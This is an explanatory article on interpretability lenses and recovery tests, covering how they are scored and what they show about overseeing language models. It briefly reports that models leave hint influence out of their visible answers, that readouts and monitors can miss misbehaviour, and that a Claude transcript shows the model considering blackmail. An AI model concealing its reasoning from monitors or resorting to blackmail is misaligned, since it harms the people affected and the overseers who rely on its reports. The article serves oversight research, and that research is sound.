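# Testing whether interpretability lenses recover known concepts, and what that shows about oversight

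## What a recovery test asks, and the background it needs

An interpretability lens is a tool that turns a language model's internal numbers into a ranked list of words. A recovery test checks the lens against an answer the tester already has. The tester gives the model a question whose solution should include an unstated idea as an intermediate step, applies the lens while the model works, and looks for that idea in the list.

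*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), gives one test item as "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". The model continues with "red". To produce that answer, it should first work out that the planet is Mars, but "Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The tester therefore looks for "Mars" in the list, and the lens passes this item if the word is near the top.

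### From the prompt to the list of words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of longer ones. "Mars" is a single token. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026), the paper from the AI company Anthropic that introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, gives an example in which the model receives "crookedly" as "cr", "ook" and "edly". The model's final output is a score for each token in its fixed vocabulary as a candidate for the next position in the text.

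A language model turns incoming tokens into outgoing scores through layers, which are stages of computation that run one after another. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses Gemma 3 4B as its test case, a small open Google model with 34 layers. At each token position, the model keeps one long vector, usually several thousand numbers, and every layer reads from that vector and adds to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. An activation is its value at one layer and one token position. The Mars prompt has ten words, so if each is one token, a single pass through Gemma produces 340 activations.

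In the first layer, an activation encodes little more than the token at its position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and "red" scores highest. The model does not convert activations into token scores at the layers in between. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes these intermediate states as "computational, but not directly verbal".

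A lens is a fixed map from an intermediate activation to a ranked list of vocabulary tokens. The list it returns at one layer and position is called a readout. "Fixed" means that nobody adjusts the lens for each new question. Gurnee and colleagues computed theirs once for each layer, from a thousand stretches of ordinary text, and then applied the same matrices to text about planets and to buggy code.

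*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, clearly explains why we might expect to find "Mars" inside the model. The natural way to work out (3 + 4) * 2 is to compute seven first. The residual stream carries the results of earlier layers to later ones, so if the model takes that route, the seven should be there in some form. The same reasoning applies to Mars. Both are intermediate concepts, which the model should compute on the way to its answer but which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. However, the model may not take that route. If its training text was full of sentences about the red fourth planet, it might get from the prompt to the colour without a separate step for the planet.

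Gurnee and colleagues ran three lenses on a prompt with this chain and got different results from the same activations. The top entry in the Jacobian lens (J-lens) list was "color" in the lower-middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens, which is older and simpler, showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in lower layers. The tuned lens, trained to match the model's final output, ranked "red" first from layer 38 onward, on a scale of 0 to 100. Intermediate concepts such as "Mars" also appeared in its lists at some layers, but ranked lower.

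A test therefore has to fix how far down the list to look. A lens recovers an expected concept if the concept appears among the top k tokens of a readout. The lens's score, called pass@k, is the fraction of expected concepts it recovers.

### Why the tester needs the answer in advance

A lens assigns a score to every token in the vocabulary, so sorting the scores gives a list of the top ten tokens for any activation, even one that holds nothing a word could describe. The list is often junk. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* gives examples from early layers, including "euw", "tav", "zinho" and a Chinese word for "locking". Such junk does little harm because nobody mistakes it for a discovery.

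Lists that look sensible are harder to judge. *J-Space* reports that, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens put "spiders" at the top of the list in layers 22 to 24 of Gemma. It also warns that a list containing "spider" looks convincing because the reader already knows the intended answer. Given ten words and a prompt, most people can find some connection. A sensible word can also fail to show what the tester wanted to learn. For example, the tuned lens's "red" fits the Mars prompt but doesn't indicate the planet.

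A lens with programming errors can also produce sensible lists. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, which presents a set of lenses for an open model, reports four incorrect constructions. Each returned plausible numbers and reasonable structure from token to token, and the errors were found only by comparison with a lens that someone else had published. The conventions at issue included details as small as whether "layer" refers to the vector that enters a block of computation or the one that leaves it.

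Checking a lens's arithmetic also doesn't show whether the lens works. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes a reimplementation of the J-lens for GPT-2, an old and small OpenAI model. The reimplementation's gradients matched the network's response to small disturbances to within one part in a million, but the replication still failed.

The text researchers use to fit a lens also affects its readout. *Sparse Readout Prism* reports that a lens fit on English and a lens fit on Chinese give different languages for the same activation. Anyone who inferred the model's inner language from either readout alone would have drawn a conclusion that depended partly on the lens.

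Before running the lens, the tester writes down the expected word, "Mars", and the token position at which to look. A list without "Mars" then counts as a miss, however suggestive its other words are. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* recommends this kind of evaluation as a sanity check on any newly built lens, but cautions that the model must be able to solve the items without writing out the steps. For the same reason, the R-lens post keeps only the fact-chain and foreign-language items that each model answers correctly. If a model never gets to "red", "Mars" may be missing because of a limitation in the model rather than in the lens.

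### Why overseers want more than the text

Oversight means people, or tools acting for them, finding and correcting problems in a model's behaviour. This is difficult because it relies mostly on text. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's plain-language summary of the J-lens research, explains that people can usually read only what a model writes, while much of its reasoning happens silently.

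Many current models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and an overseer can have a second model screen that text for trouble. How well the screening works depends on how closely the text matches the model's computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists that match as one of five conditions for such monitoring to work, and after-the-fact rationalisation as one way it can fail. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), citing experiments from 2023, also cautions that written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced an answer.

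*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) measured the gap by giving open-weight reasoning models misleading hints and comparing their thinking text with the answers that users see. A monitor that read only the visible answer would have missed 55.4% of the cases where the thinking text acknowledged the hint's influence. It would have missed more than 90% for Step-3.5-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, though cut-off outputs account for a little of Step-3.5-Flash's figure.

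Reading the thinking text as well closes that part of the gap. It does not help with the 11.8% of cases in which the models acknowledged the hint in neither place. The study recommends monitoring activations for these cases. The figure is good evidence that text leaves something out, but not yet evidence that a lens would catch it.

Written reasoning is still useful for oversight. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites evaluations in which most frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, and a study in which models struggled to evade monitors on tasks they could not do without a chain of thought. On the Mars item, by contrast, the model can complete every step in one pass, before its first word of output, so there is no written reasoning to inspect. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* predicts that larger models will fit more steps into a single pass,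 and therefore recommends tools that read activations as a complement and backup to reading chains of thought.

### Four questions about one word

A recovery test measures whether a lens recovers the concept we expect. If that concept is "Mars" and it appears in the top k, the lens has recovered it on this item, and a few hundred items of different kinds would show how often the lens recovers the expected concept. The test doesn't show whether the model uses the concept, what we can conclude when nothing appears, or whether an overseer finds more problems with the tool than without it, though these questions are easy to confuse with recovery when looking at a readout.

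A lens may recover a concept that the model doesn't use. Anthropic compares such a readout to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. "Mars" might appear in the readout while the computation that leads to "red" runs somewhere else. Researchers test for this by intervening on the activation. On a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. If those components had only tracked the computation, the swap would not have changed the answer. One swap is only anecdotal evidence, so the test should be judged by its success rate over many prompts.

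If "Mars" never appears, the model may have reached "red" by some other route, or the planet may be present in a form that this lens cannot translate. For example, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* reports that on the token "Verona", the R-lens, a modified J-lens, ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below a thousand other tokens. The concept may also lack a single-token name. When the intermediate concept was photosynthesis, the best that Gurnee and colleagues could get from the J-lens was "phot". A concept's absence from the readout means little until the tester can rule out such explanations.

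An overseer knows less than the tester, who knew both the word and where to look for it. For a one-line prompt of ten tokens, top-ten lists across 34 layers contain 3,400 entries, and an overseer could miss the one that matters. Recovery rates don't measure whether an overseer would notice it. Testing that requires giving some investigators the readouts and comparing what they find with what others find without them.

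*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* finds the J-lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses about a model but less useful for validating them, and asks for more data on its false positives. Gurnee and colleagues think the lens could flag transcripts for review at scale, but they do not claim that monitoring with it would be enough. Misbehaviour that training has reinforced into a fixed, automatic circuit might not show up in the readouts.

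## How each lens turns an activation into words

The logit lens, tuned lens, J-lens and R-lens all end by passing a vector through the model's final normalization and unembedding, then sorting the scores. The logit lens passes in the raw activation. The tuned lens first applies a map trained to predict the model's output, while the J-lens and R-lens first apply a map computed from the model's derivatives. The template lens skips the unembedding and compares the activation with a separate vector for each word.

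### The logit lens

The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the last one. For an activation h, its readout is

softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm rescales the vector to a standard size, as the model does before scoring tokens. W_U is the unembedding, and softmax turns the raw scores, called logits, into probabilities without changing their order. The lens needs no fitting because the model already contains every part of the formula.

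Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, explain what the logit lens assumes. The final vector is h plus the sum of the updates from all later layers. The logit lens sets that sum to zero, so its readout is what the model would output if the remaining layers added nothing. This assumption is nearly true close to the output but not in earlier layers. On the spider prompt that *J-Space* ran through Gemma, the readouts from the lower layers were "been", "not" and "a". "Spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26 of 34, and "eight" at layer 29.

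The logit lens is more reliable on some models than on others. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 on GPT-2, where its readouts move fairly steadily toward the model's final prediction. Belrose and colleagues found it much less reliable on several other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often just the token the model had read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it favoured certain words whatever the text. When averaged over a dataset, its word probabilities differed from the model's own by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the averaged probabilities of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by 0.0068 bits.

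Belrose and colleagues give two causes for the logit lens's errors. Later layers' updates don't average out to zero, so dropping them shifts every readout in the same direction. Models also store information along different directions at different depths, which they call representational drift, but the unembedding fits only the directions that the last layer uses.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each cause:

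softmax(W_U norm(A h + b))

The vector b stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix A converts one layer's directions into the final layer's. Each layer has its own A and b. Belrose and colleagues ran the model on ordinary text and adjusted A and b to bring the lens's next-token probabilities closer to the model's final ones. They measured the difference between the two distributions with KL divergence, a standard measure. This training needs no human labels. It also doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks, because the only target is the model's own output.

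The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, and it does so better than the logit lens at every depth, with far less bias. But predicting the output is the wrong goal for recovery tests. If an activation carries "Mars", and "Mars" in such a sentence usually leads to "red", training pushes the lens towards "red". Gurnee and colleagues saw this on several kinds of text. On the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the tuned lens returned the next letter of the sequence, and on a poem it returned whitespace.

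In roughly the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that the tuned lens hardly depended on the activation. A was close to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and almost all of the lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b. Since b is the same for every input, the lens's output was in effect a good guess about text in general.

### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens also puts a matrix between the activation and the unembedding:

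softmax(W_U norm(J h))

Here J is measured from the model, not trained towards a target. Suppose we change one number in an activation very slightly and record how much each number in the final residual-stream vector changes. Dividing each of these changes by the original change, and repeating this for every number in the activation, gives a matrix called the Jacobian. If the residual stream has 4,096 numbers, the Jacobian is 4,096 by 4,096.

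A single prompt yields many such matrices, one for each pair of a source position, where the change happens, and a target position, the same or later, where its effect appears. J is their average over source positions, target positions and prompts. The thousand sequences that Gurnee and colleagues used were 128 tokens long and came from text similar to the model's training data. Their pseudocode amounts to five steps:

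1. Run the model on one sequence and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Pick one coordinate of the final vector. Starting from that coordinate at all positions at once, run backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to trace an output back through the network. This gives the gradient of the coordinate, summed over all target positions, with respect to every stored activation.
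3. At each layer, average the gradient over the source positions. The result is one row of that layer's matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every coordinate, which fills in the matrices for all layers together.
5. Repeat the whole procedure for the other sequences, and average the matrices entry by entry.

Step 2 includes target positions before the source, but they contribute nothing because a token in these models cannot affect earlier ones. The pseudocode also sums over target positions, whereas the formula averages over them. Anthropic's reference code, *jacobian-lens*, documents the same choice to sum. For sequences of equal length, the two versions differ only by a constant factor (64.5 for 128 tokens), which the normalization removes.

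Replacing J with the identity matrix gives exactly the logit lens. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation for small open models, checks its code this way and finds zero difference between the two outputs. It also compares the computed matrix with the measured effect of perturbing the activations, and the two agree to within about 2%.

The product W_U J has one row per vocabulary token, called that token's J-lens vector. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with the activation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) also describes this vector, once the linear part of the normalization is folded into the unembedding, as the direction in which a small push raises the token's score fastest, on average over contexts. The same vector can therefore be used to read a concept and to add or remove it.

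### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy model has two numbers in its residual stream and two words in its vocabulary. The unembedding scores "Mars" by the first number and "red" by the second, so a final vector of (1, 0) means "Mars". The layers after the midpoint turn every vector clockwise by 90 degrees, which sends (x, y) to (y, −x). At the midpoint, (0, 1) therefore means "Mars", because the later layers turn it into (1, 0).

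The logit lens applies the unembedding directly to (0, 1). It gives "Mars" a score of 0 and "red" a score of 1, or 27% and 73% after softmax, so it ranks the wrong word first.

The J-lens uses a matrix, J, that records how a tiny change in each midpoint number changes the final numbers. Raising the first midpoint number lowers the second final number by the same amount, and raising the second midpoint number raises the first final number by the same amount. J therefore has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Multiplying J by (0, 1) gives (1, 0), so "Mars" now has 73%.

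A tuned lens would learn the same turn in the toy model, because the model's output is "Mars". The two methods differ when a later layer converts "Mars" into "red", as in the real prompt.

The toy model turns vectors the same way every time, but the Jacobians of real layers vary with context. If the later layers turned vectors by 60 degrees in half of all contexts and by 120 degrees in the rest, the average matrix would still be a 90-degree turn, about 13% smaller, and normalization would undo the shrinkage. But if they turned vectors 90 degrees clockwise in half of contexts and 90 degrees anticlockwise in the rest, the average would be zero and the J-lens could not read anything. The method depends on the model processing a concept in a broadly consistent way across contexts.

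### Why the average matters

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with effects specific to that prompt. Averaging over many contexts shrinks the prompt-specific effects. Suppose a small push along the direction for France raises the later score of "France" by 0.1 in every context, since almost any text that involves the country may later name it. The same push raises the score of "Paris" by 2, but only in prompts that ask for the capital. A Jacobian from one of those prompts would rank "Paris" first. If one context in a hundred asks for the capital, the average effect on "Paris" is 0.02, so the averaged Jacobian ranks "France" first.

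This is why Gurnee and colleagues describe the readout as the words an activation makes the model more likely to produce across contexts. A high rank for "France" does not predict that the word will appear in this particular text.

*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives another reason to prefer derivatives to a fitted regression. A regression from activations about basketball to final vectors would also capture whatever tends to occur with basketball, including associations that later layers compute. A derivative measures the effect of a vanishingly small increase, too small to trigger those later computations.

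I think the review's explanation holds, though the distinction between causal and correlational lenses is less clean than it first looks. Yan and colleagues prove that if activations follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the best linear regression from the activation to the average of present and future final vectors. The contrast in the review would then disappear. But the proof treats the final vectors as a function of one activation alone. In a real model, they also depend on activations at other positions. A regression slope includes the effects of those other activations when they are correlated with the first, whereas a derivative holds them fixed. The tuned lens also targets only the next token.

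The same theory suggests why the J-lens gives junk in early layers. The average Jacobian is inaccurate when the effect of a push through the remaining layers depends heavily on the push's size and starting point, or when activations are far from Gaussian. Yan and colleagues measured both errors in the open model Qwen3-8B and found that they shrink as the source layer gets closer to the output. They describe the work as unfinished, and they tested only one model.

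### The J-space

A vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can typically be combined to reproduce any activation, usually in many ways. Saying that an activation "contains" some J-lens vectors is therefore meaningful only if we limit how many can be used.

In *J-Space*, Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative coefficients. They usually set k to 25 or less. To estimate how many vectors an activation uses, they kept adding vectors until the next one improved the reconstruction less than a random direction would. The median in the middle layers was about 25.

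Adding two members of the J-space can give a vector outside it, so it is not an ordinary vector space. In the toy model, the J-lens vectors are (0, 1) for "Mars" and (−1, 0) for "red". With k set to 1, the J-space is two rays from the origin, one along each vector. The activation (1, 1) lies on neither ray. Its J-space component is the nearest point in the J-space, (0, 1), and the remainder is (1, 0). With k set to 2, the J-space is a cone, the whole quarter-plane between the rays. In a real model, it is a union of a vast number of cones, one for each choice of k tokens.

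Finding the exact nearest point would mean trying every combination, so Gurnee and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. The resulting list often differs from the ordinary top 25. An activation close to the vector for "spider" also scores highly on "spiders", but once the sum includes one of them, the other adds little. In Claude, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in residual stream activations.

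### The R-lens

The R-lens, released in August 2026, is a response to the J-lens's poor readouts in early layers. Backpropagation passes through every later layer to reach these, and the developers suspected that errors build up along the way. They kept the J-lens fit and formula but changed three rules for the backward pass. The new rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs so that the shares add up to the whole, a property that ordinary gradients violate in three places.

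Doubling a vector doesn't change its normalized version, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. A gradient-based attribution would therefore give the vector zero contribution. The R-lens restores the contribution by treating the normalization's divisor as a constant.

Many models use an activation function called SiLU, which multiplies its input z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = 2, the factor is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by the input gives 2.18, which is more than the output. The R-lens holds the factor fixed, so the slope it uses is 0.88, and multiplying that by the input gives 1.76, the same as the output.

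Some parts of each layer, called gates, multiply two branches together. If the branches carry 3 and 2, the output is 6, but gradient-based attribution assigns the full 6 to each branch, for a total of 12. The R-lens halves each share so that the total is 6.

The rules don't change attention, the mechanism that moves information between token positions. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks, the R-lens also freezes the choice of sub-networks. None of this changes what the model computes in its forward pass, and it adds negligible overhead.

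The R-lens matrix is harder to interpret because it is no longer the true first-order effect of changing an activation. Its definition therefore gives less reason to expect that pushing an activation along its vectors will change the output as predicted, and only interventions can settle whether it does. The R-lens also had no advantage over the J-lens on the smallest models its developers tried.

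### The template lens

These four lenses can output only single tokens. On a transcript in which Claude considers blackmail, the J-lens's top entries included the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens to handle whole words.

Gurnee and colleagues began with a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that never use the word but lead naturally up to it and stop just before it would appear. The researchers then ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the last position, separately for each layer. They built the word's template from this mean activation.

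Centring then subtracts the average for all the other words, which removes what contexts share regardless of the next word. Whitening multiplies the result by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, with a small constant added for numerical stability. The covariance matrix records how strongly activations vary along each direction, so multiplying by its inverse discounts directions that vary widely whatever the next word is. The result is the direction that best separates contexts leading to this word from all the others. To read an activation, the lens projects it onto every template and ranks the words.

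The same theorem that Yan and colleagues use links the templates to the J-lens. For Gaussian activations, a word's template approximates the average gradient of the probability of saying that word. But templates come from correlations, as the tuned lens does, and both sometimes produce the final answer in early layers. A few words also rank highly on many transcripts where they are irrelevant, and the developers deleted them from the list. Even at the final layer, the model's next word was among the lens's top ten only 67% of the time. Each template takes a few hundred passes through the model, and the lens can return only words on the list.

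### Choices in building a J-lens

The J-lens formula leaves several details for the builder to settle. Gurnee and colleagues tested the main ones on Claude Sonnet 4.5, measuring how often each version of the lens recovered known concepts and how much the model's output changed when they removed that version's vectors.

First, the derivative in the formula ends at the final layer, but the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer earlier. Including the final layer sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because that layer mostly adjusts next-token probabilities.

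A change in an activation can affect later tokens by altering the information that attention moves or by altering which tokens the model attends to. Gurnee and colleagues tried freezing the attention pattern so that only the first effect counts. Removing this version's vectors had a somewhat larger effect on the output.

The choice between present and future tokens seems to matter more. A version that counts only effects on the current position resembles the logit lens, and *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* reports that it only mildly outperforms the logit lens on recovery. Most of the J-lens's advantage in the scores comes from future tokens. For example, in the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model may already have retrieved "basketball" at the token "Jordan", but it would rarely output that word next. The review also cautions that the scores count a concept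 as recovered if it appears at any layer, so they can miss an improvement in the middle layers if the concept is still there in later layers, where the logit lens works well.

Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs supplies most of the Jacobian's total strength, so the average over positions is uneven. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one just after it, and others involve a few positions that affect, or respond to, many others. Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs raised the average number of layer-and-position cells that showed the expected concept from 18.7 to 22.1. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered it to 16.5, so some of the weaker pairs carry information.

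Using the median of the matrices instead of the mean made little difference, though the mean with the penultimate layer as the target was slightly better at recovery. Leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence didn't meaningfully improve results either.

Corpus size mattered surprisingly little. With as few as 10 sequences, the J-lens beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more text improved it modestly. *jacobian-lens* describes about 100 prompts as usable, and the outside reviewer's main replication used 25. Using fewer sequences saves computation because the method needs one backward pass per coordinate per sequence, or about four million passes for a 4,096-wide model and 1,000 sequences, before any batching. With small corpora, *JLence* computed the matrices on an Apple laptop chip in about 90 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 20 minutes for one with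 9 billion. The reviewer's team needed about an hour on eight data-centre GPUs to process four prompts with a 397-billion-parameter model.

### Lenses among other tools

The main alternatives differ from lenses in the resources they need, their vocabulary and how easily they produce a false description. A linear probe is a classifier that detects one property, such as whether a text is in Spanish. It takes little compute to run but needs labelled examples for every concept, and it may detect something that only accompanies the concept in those examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its own dictionary of features, so it can pick up concepts with no one-word name. Training one takes a lot of compute, and someone then has to work out what each feature means and may describe it wrongly. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* predicts that SAEs will capture more of the important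 concepts than the J-lens does, along with many more unimportant ones. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has the widest vocabulary, since it writes free text, and the greatest risk of inventing details. Its two models are trained together, so, as Gurnee and colleagues warn, the first may learn to write ungrounded details that the second has learned to use. The J-lens cannot make up a sentence, and it takes little compute to run after being fitted once, but it can rank an irrelevant word highly.

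## How a recovery test is built and scored

Before anyone sees a readout, a recovery test has to settle which word counts, where to look for it and how far down the list to go. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does this with six sets of prompts, on which Gurnee and colleagues compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens. Later groups have reused these sets or adopted similar ones. The procedure for each prompt is as follows:

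1. Write a prompt that should lead the model through an intermediate concept.
2. Write down the word for that concept, which must be a single token. A prompt can have more than one such concept.
3. Choose one token position for the readout.
4. Run the model and apply the lens at that position in every layer.
5. Record the best rank that the word reaches in any layer. If that rank is k or better, the lens has recovered the concept at k.

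Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gives each word 25 chances to appear.

The table shows one prompt of each kind. The multihop example comes from the instructions for *jacobian-lens*, and the arithmetic one is only an illustration. The other four come from the R-lens work, which used similar sets but left out arithmetic.

| Prompt set | Example | Expected word |
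|---|---|---|
| Multihop | "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" | Italy |
| Multilingual | Spanish for "the opposite of 'big' is" | small |
| Order of operations | (3 + 4) * 2 | seven |
| Association | A woman can't buy groceries without strangers pointing and holding up their phones | fame |
| Typo | "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant" | restaurant |
| Poetry | "A wagging tail came bounding through the fog," as the first line of a couplet | dog |

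These words are intermediate in different senses. "Italy" is a step toward "euro" that the model never has to write. "Small" is the answer in another language. "Restaurant" is a corrected form of a word in the prompt, and "dog" is a word the model may well write one line later. Averaging over the six sets mixes several abilities, so the score for each set is more informative.

The choice of token position also matters. The *jacobian-lens* example reads the prompt about the boot at the second-to-last token, which is "boot" if each word is one token. At that point the model has enough information to identify Italy but does not yet have to name the currency, so the currency is less likely to displace the country from the list.

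Anthropic made both the lens and the synthetic prompts that test it, but the prompts are public, so anyone can rerun the test. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) took 103 prompts with single-token concepts from the multihop set.

### From ranks to a single score

Suppose a set has four concepts, and the best ranks a lens gives them are 1, 3, 12 and 200. One concept ranks first, so pass@1 is 0.25. Two are in the top ten, so pass@10 is 0.5. Similarly, pass@100 is 0.75 and pass@1000 is 1.

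Gurnee and colleagues reduce this curve to one number, the area under pass@k plotted against log k over a range of k. The area is scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. On a logarithmic axis, the step from rank 1 to rank 10 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. That suits a tool for human readers, who will notice the difference between ranks 1 and 10 far more than between ranks 500 and 510.

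We can also work out the area one concept at a time. A concept with best rank r adds nothing to the curve until k reaches r, and adds its full share from there on. If K is the largest k in the range, the concept counts for log K − log r out of a total length of log K. Its score is therefore

1 − log r / log K

or zero if r is larger than K. The area is the average of these scores. The table applies the formula to the four ranks for two assumed values of K.

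| Best rank | Score if K = 1,000 | Score if K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.56 |

The readouts are identical in both columns, yet the mean differs by 0.12. Two research groups can therefore compare their areas only if they used the same K.

Very different lenses can also share a score. With K at 1,000, a lens that ranks 68 of 100 concepts first and misses the other 32 completely scores 0.68, as does a lens that ranks every concept ninth. Someone who reads only the top five words would find 68 concepts with the first lens and none with the second. Publishing the pass@k curve along with its area avoids this problem.

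### One layer or many

The R-lens's developers instead score their lenses by computing pass@10 separately at each layer, then averaging over layers and prompt sets. A concept that is in the top ten at 5 of 25 layers scores 1 under the any-layer rule and 0.2 under the layer average.

The any-layer score measures whether the concept can be found in at least one layer, while the layer average measures the share of layers that show it. For example, in the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the developers found "basketball" at layer 4 with the R-lens and at layer 20 with the J-lens. Both lenses pass under the any-layer score, so only the layer average reflects that the R-lens finds the concept earlier. The average suits the developers' purpose because they recommend the R-lens mainly for following a computation through the layers. They expect less benefit for detecting whether a concept is present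 at all, since the J-lens also finds most of the R-lens's early concepts, but in later layers.

A layer average is ambiguous. A value of 0.2 could mean that every concept appears in a fifth of the layers, or that a fifth of the concepts appear in every layer. Its practical maximum is also well below 1. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, J-lens readouts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, so a concept visible throughout that range and nowhere else would score about 0.54.

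The two scores are easy to confuse. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, reports a run of the six released sets on a small open model with 0.8 billion parameters. It computes the area from each concept's best rank over layers 1 to 23, so a concept that ranks first in a single layer already gets full marks. The area therefore can't show whether concepts become readable earlier or across more layers, although the tutorial interprets a higher area that way. A separate count in the tutorial gives better evidence about depth. The share of concepts that the J-lens ranks higher than the logit lens does rises from 16% in the early layers to a peak of 60% at layer 17.

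Yan and colleagues also look beyond a single position, counting every combination of layer and position in which the concept is in the top ten. The count shows how widely a concept spreads, but longer prompts have more combinations to count, and a set with high counts dominates the average. For example, when they kept only the strongest 20% of position pairs, about two-fifths of the gain came from the multilingual set, where the count rose from 40.1 to 48.4. On multihop prompts, the count fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. A higher average therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the lens finds any concept it previously missed.

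### Taking the best of many readouts

The any-layer rule gives a lens many attempts at each concept. Suppose a loosely related word has a 2% chance of being in the top ten at each layer. If the layers were independent, its chance of being there in at least one of 25 layers would be about 40%. If the tester also searched ten token positions, it would be above 99%. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the true figures would be lower, but a hit at one layer out of many is still much weaker evidence than a hit at a layer chosen beforehand.

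The rule also favours lenses whose lists vary from layer to layer. The tuned lens tends to repeat the answer the model is about to give, so 25 of its lists may contain few distinct words. A lens that returns different words at each layer has more chances to include the right one, even if many of the others are junk.

Fixing the range of layers in advance reduces the problem. Before evaluating any prompts, Gong and colleagues located a middle band of layers in each model from the geometry of its activations and the persistence of readouts. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) takes its layers from the 38% to 92% range that Gurnee and colleagues reported, without using the labels to be predicted.

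A random baseline with the same number of attempts is also useful. Gong and colleagues randomly shuffled the ranking at each layer and applied their usual rule that a hit at any layer in the band counts. The shuffled rankings placed the target in the top ten for at most 0.33% of prompts, so chance hits are negligible at k = 10. They matter more at larger k. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 25 independent shuffles, a given token has about a 15% chance of reaching the top 1,000 at least once, so an area score that extends to k = 1,000 includes some chance hits.

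The token position a tester chooses to read can favour one lens over another. In the association and poetry sets, the token that follows the chosen position is a period or a newline. The tuned lens was trained to predict next tokens, so it is likely to return punctuation there whatever else the activation holds. Gurnee and colleagues give this explanation for why it recovers almost nothing on these sets. The result is a reason to be cautious about using the tuned lens at such positions, but it does not show how the lens would perform a few tokens earlier. Testers could find out by naming two or three positions in advance and reporting the results for each separately.

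### Common tokens and the GPT-2 replication

A shuffled baseline gives every token an equal chance of a high rank, but real lenses don't, and a comma or a common word may rank high on almost any activation. An attempt to replicate the J-lens on GPT-2 ran into this problem and shows how easily a rank can mislead.

The researcher fitted the J-lens to GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters, and compared it with the logit lens at 11 layers. For each of 60 prompts not used in the fitting, the researcher looked up the rank of the model's top next-token prediction in each lens's list. The logit lens had the better median rank at all 11 layers, always between 1 and 43. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and improved to between about 5 and 38 only in the last two.

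The J-lens also averages over effects on future tokens, so the researcher tried predicting tokens one to five places ahead from layer 9. The J-lens did worse at every distance, by 8 to 9 nats, where 8 nats corresponds to a probability about 3,000 times smaller.

The researcher then tried to find out whether some flaw in the set-up had caused the result:

- **More text.** Fitting the lens on 150 sequences rather than 30 changed almost nothing.
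- **Token frequency.** The last step of both lenses adds a fixed amount to each token's score, whatever the activation. Across a sample of 300,000 tokens, this amount had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so common tokens start with an advantage. Subtracting it moved the logit lens's median rank at layer 0 from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. GPT-2's vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens. The logit lens still won at all 11 layers.
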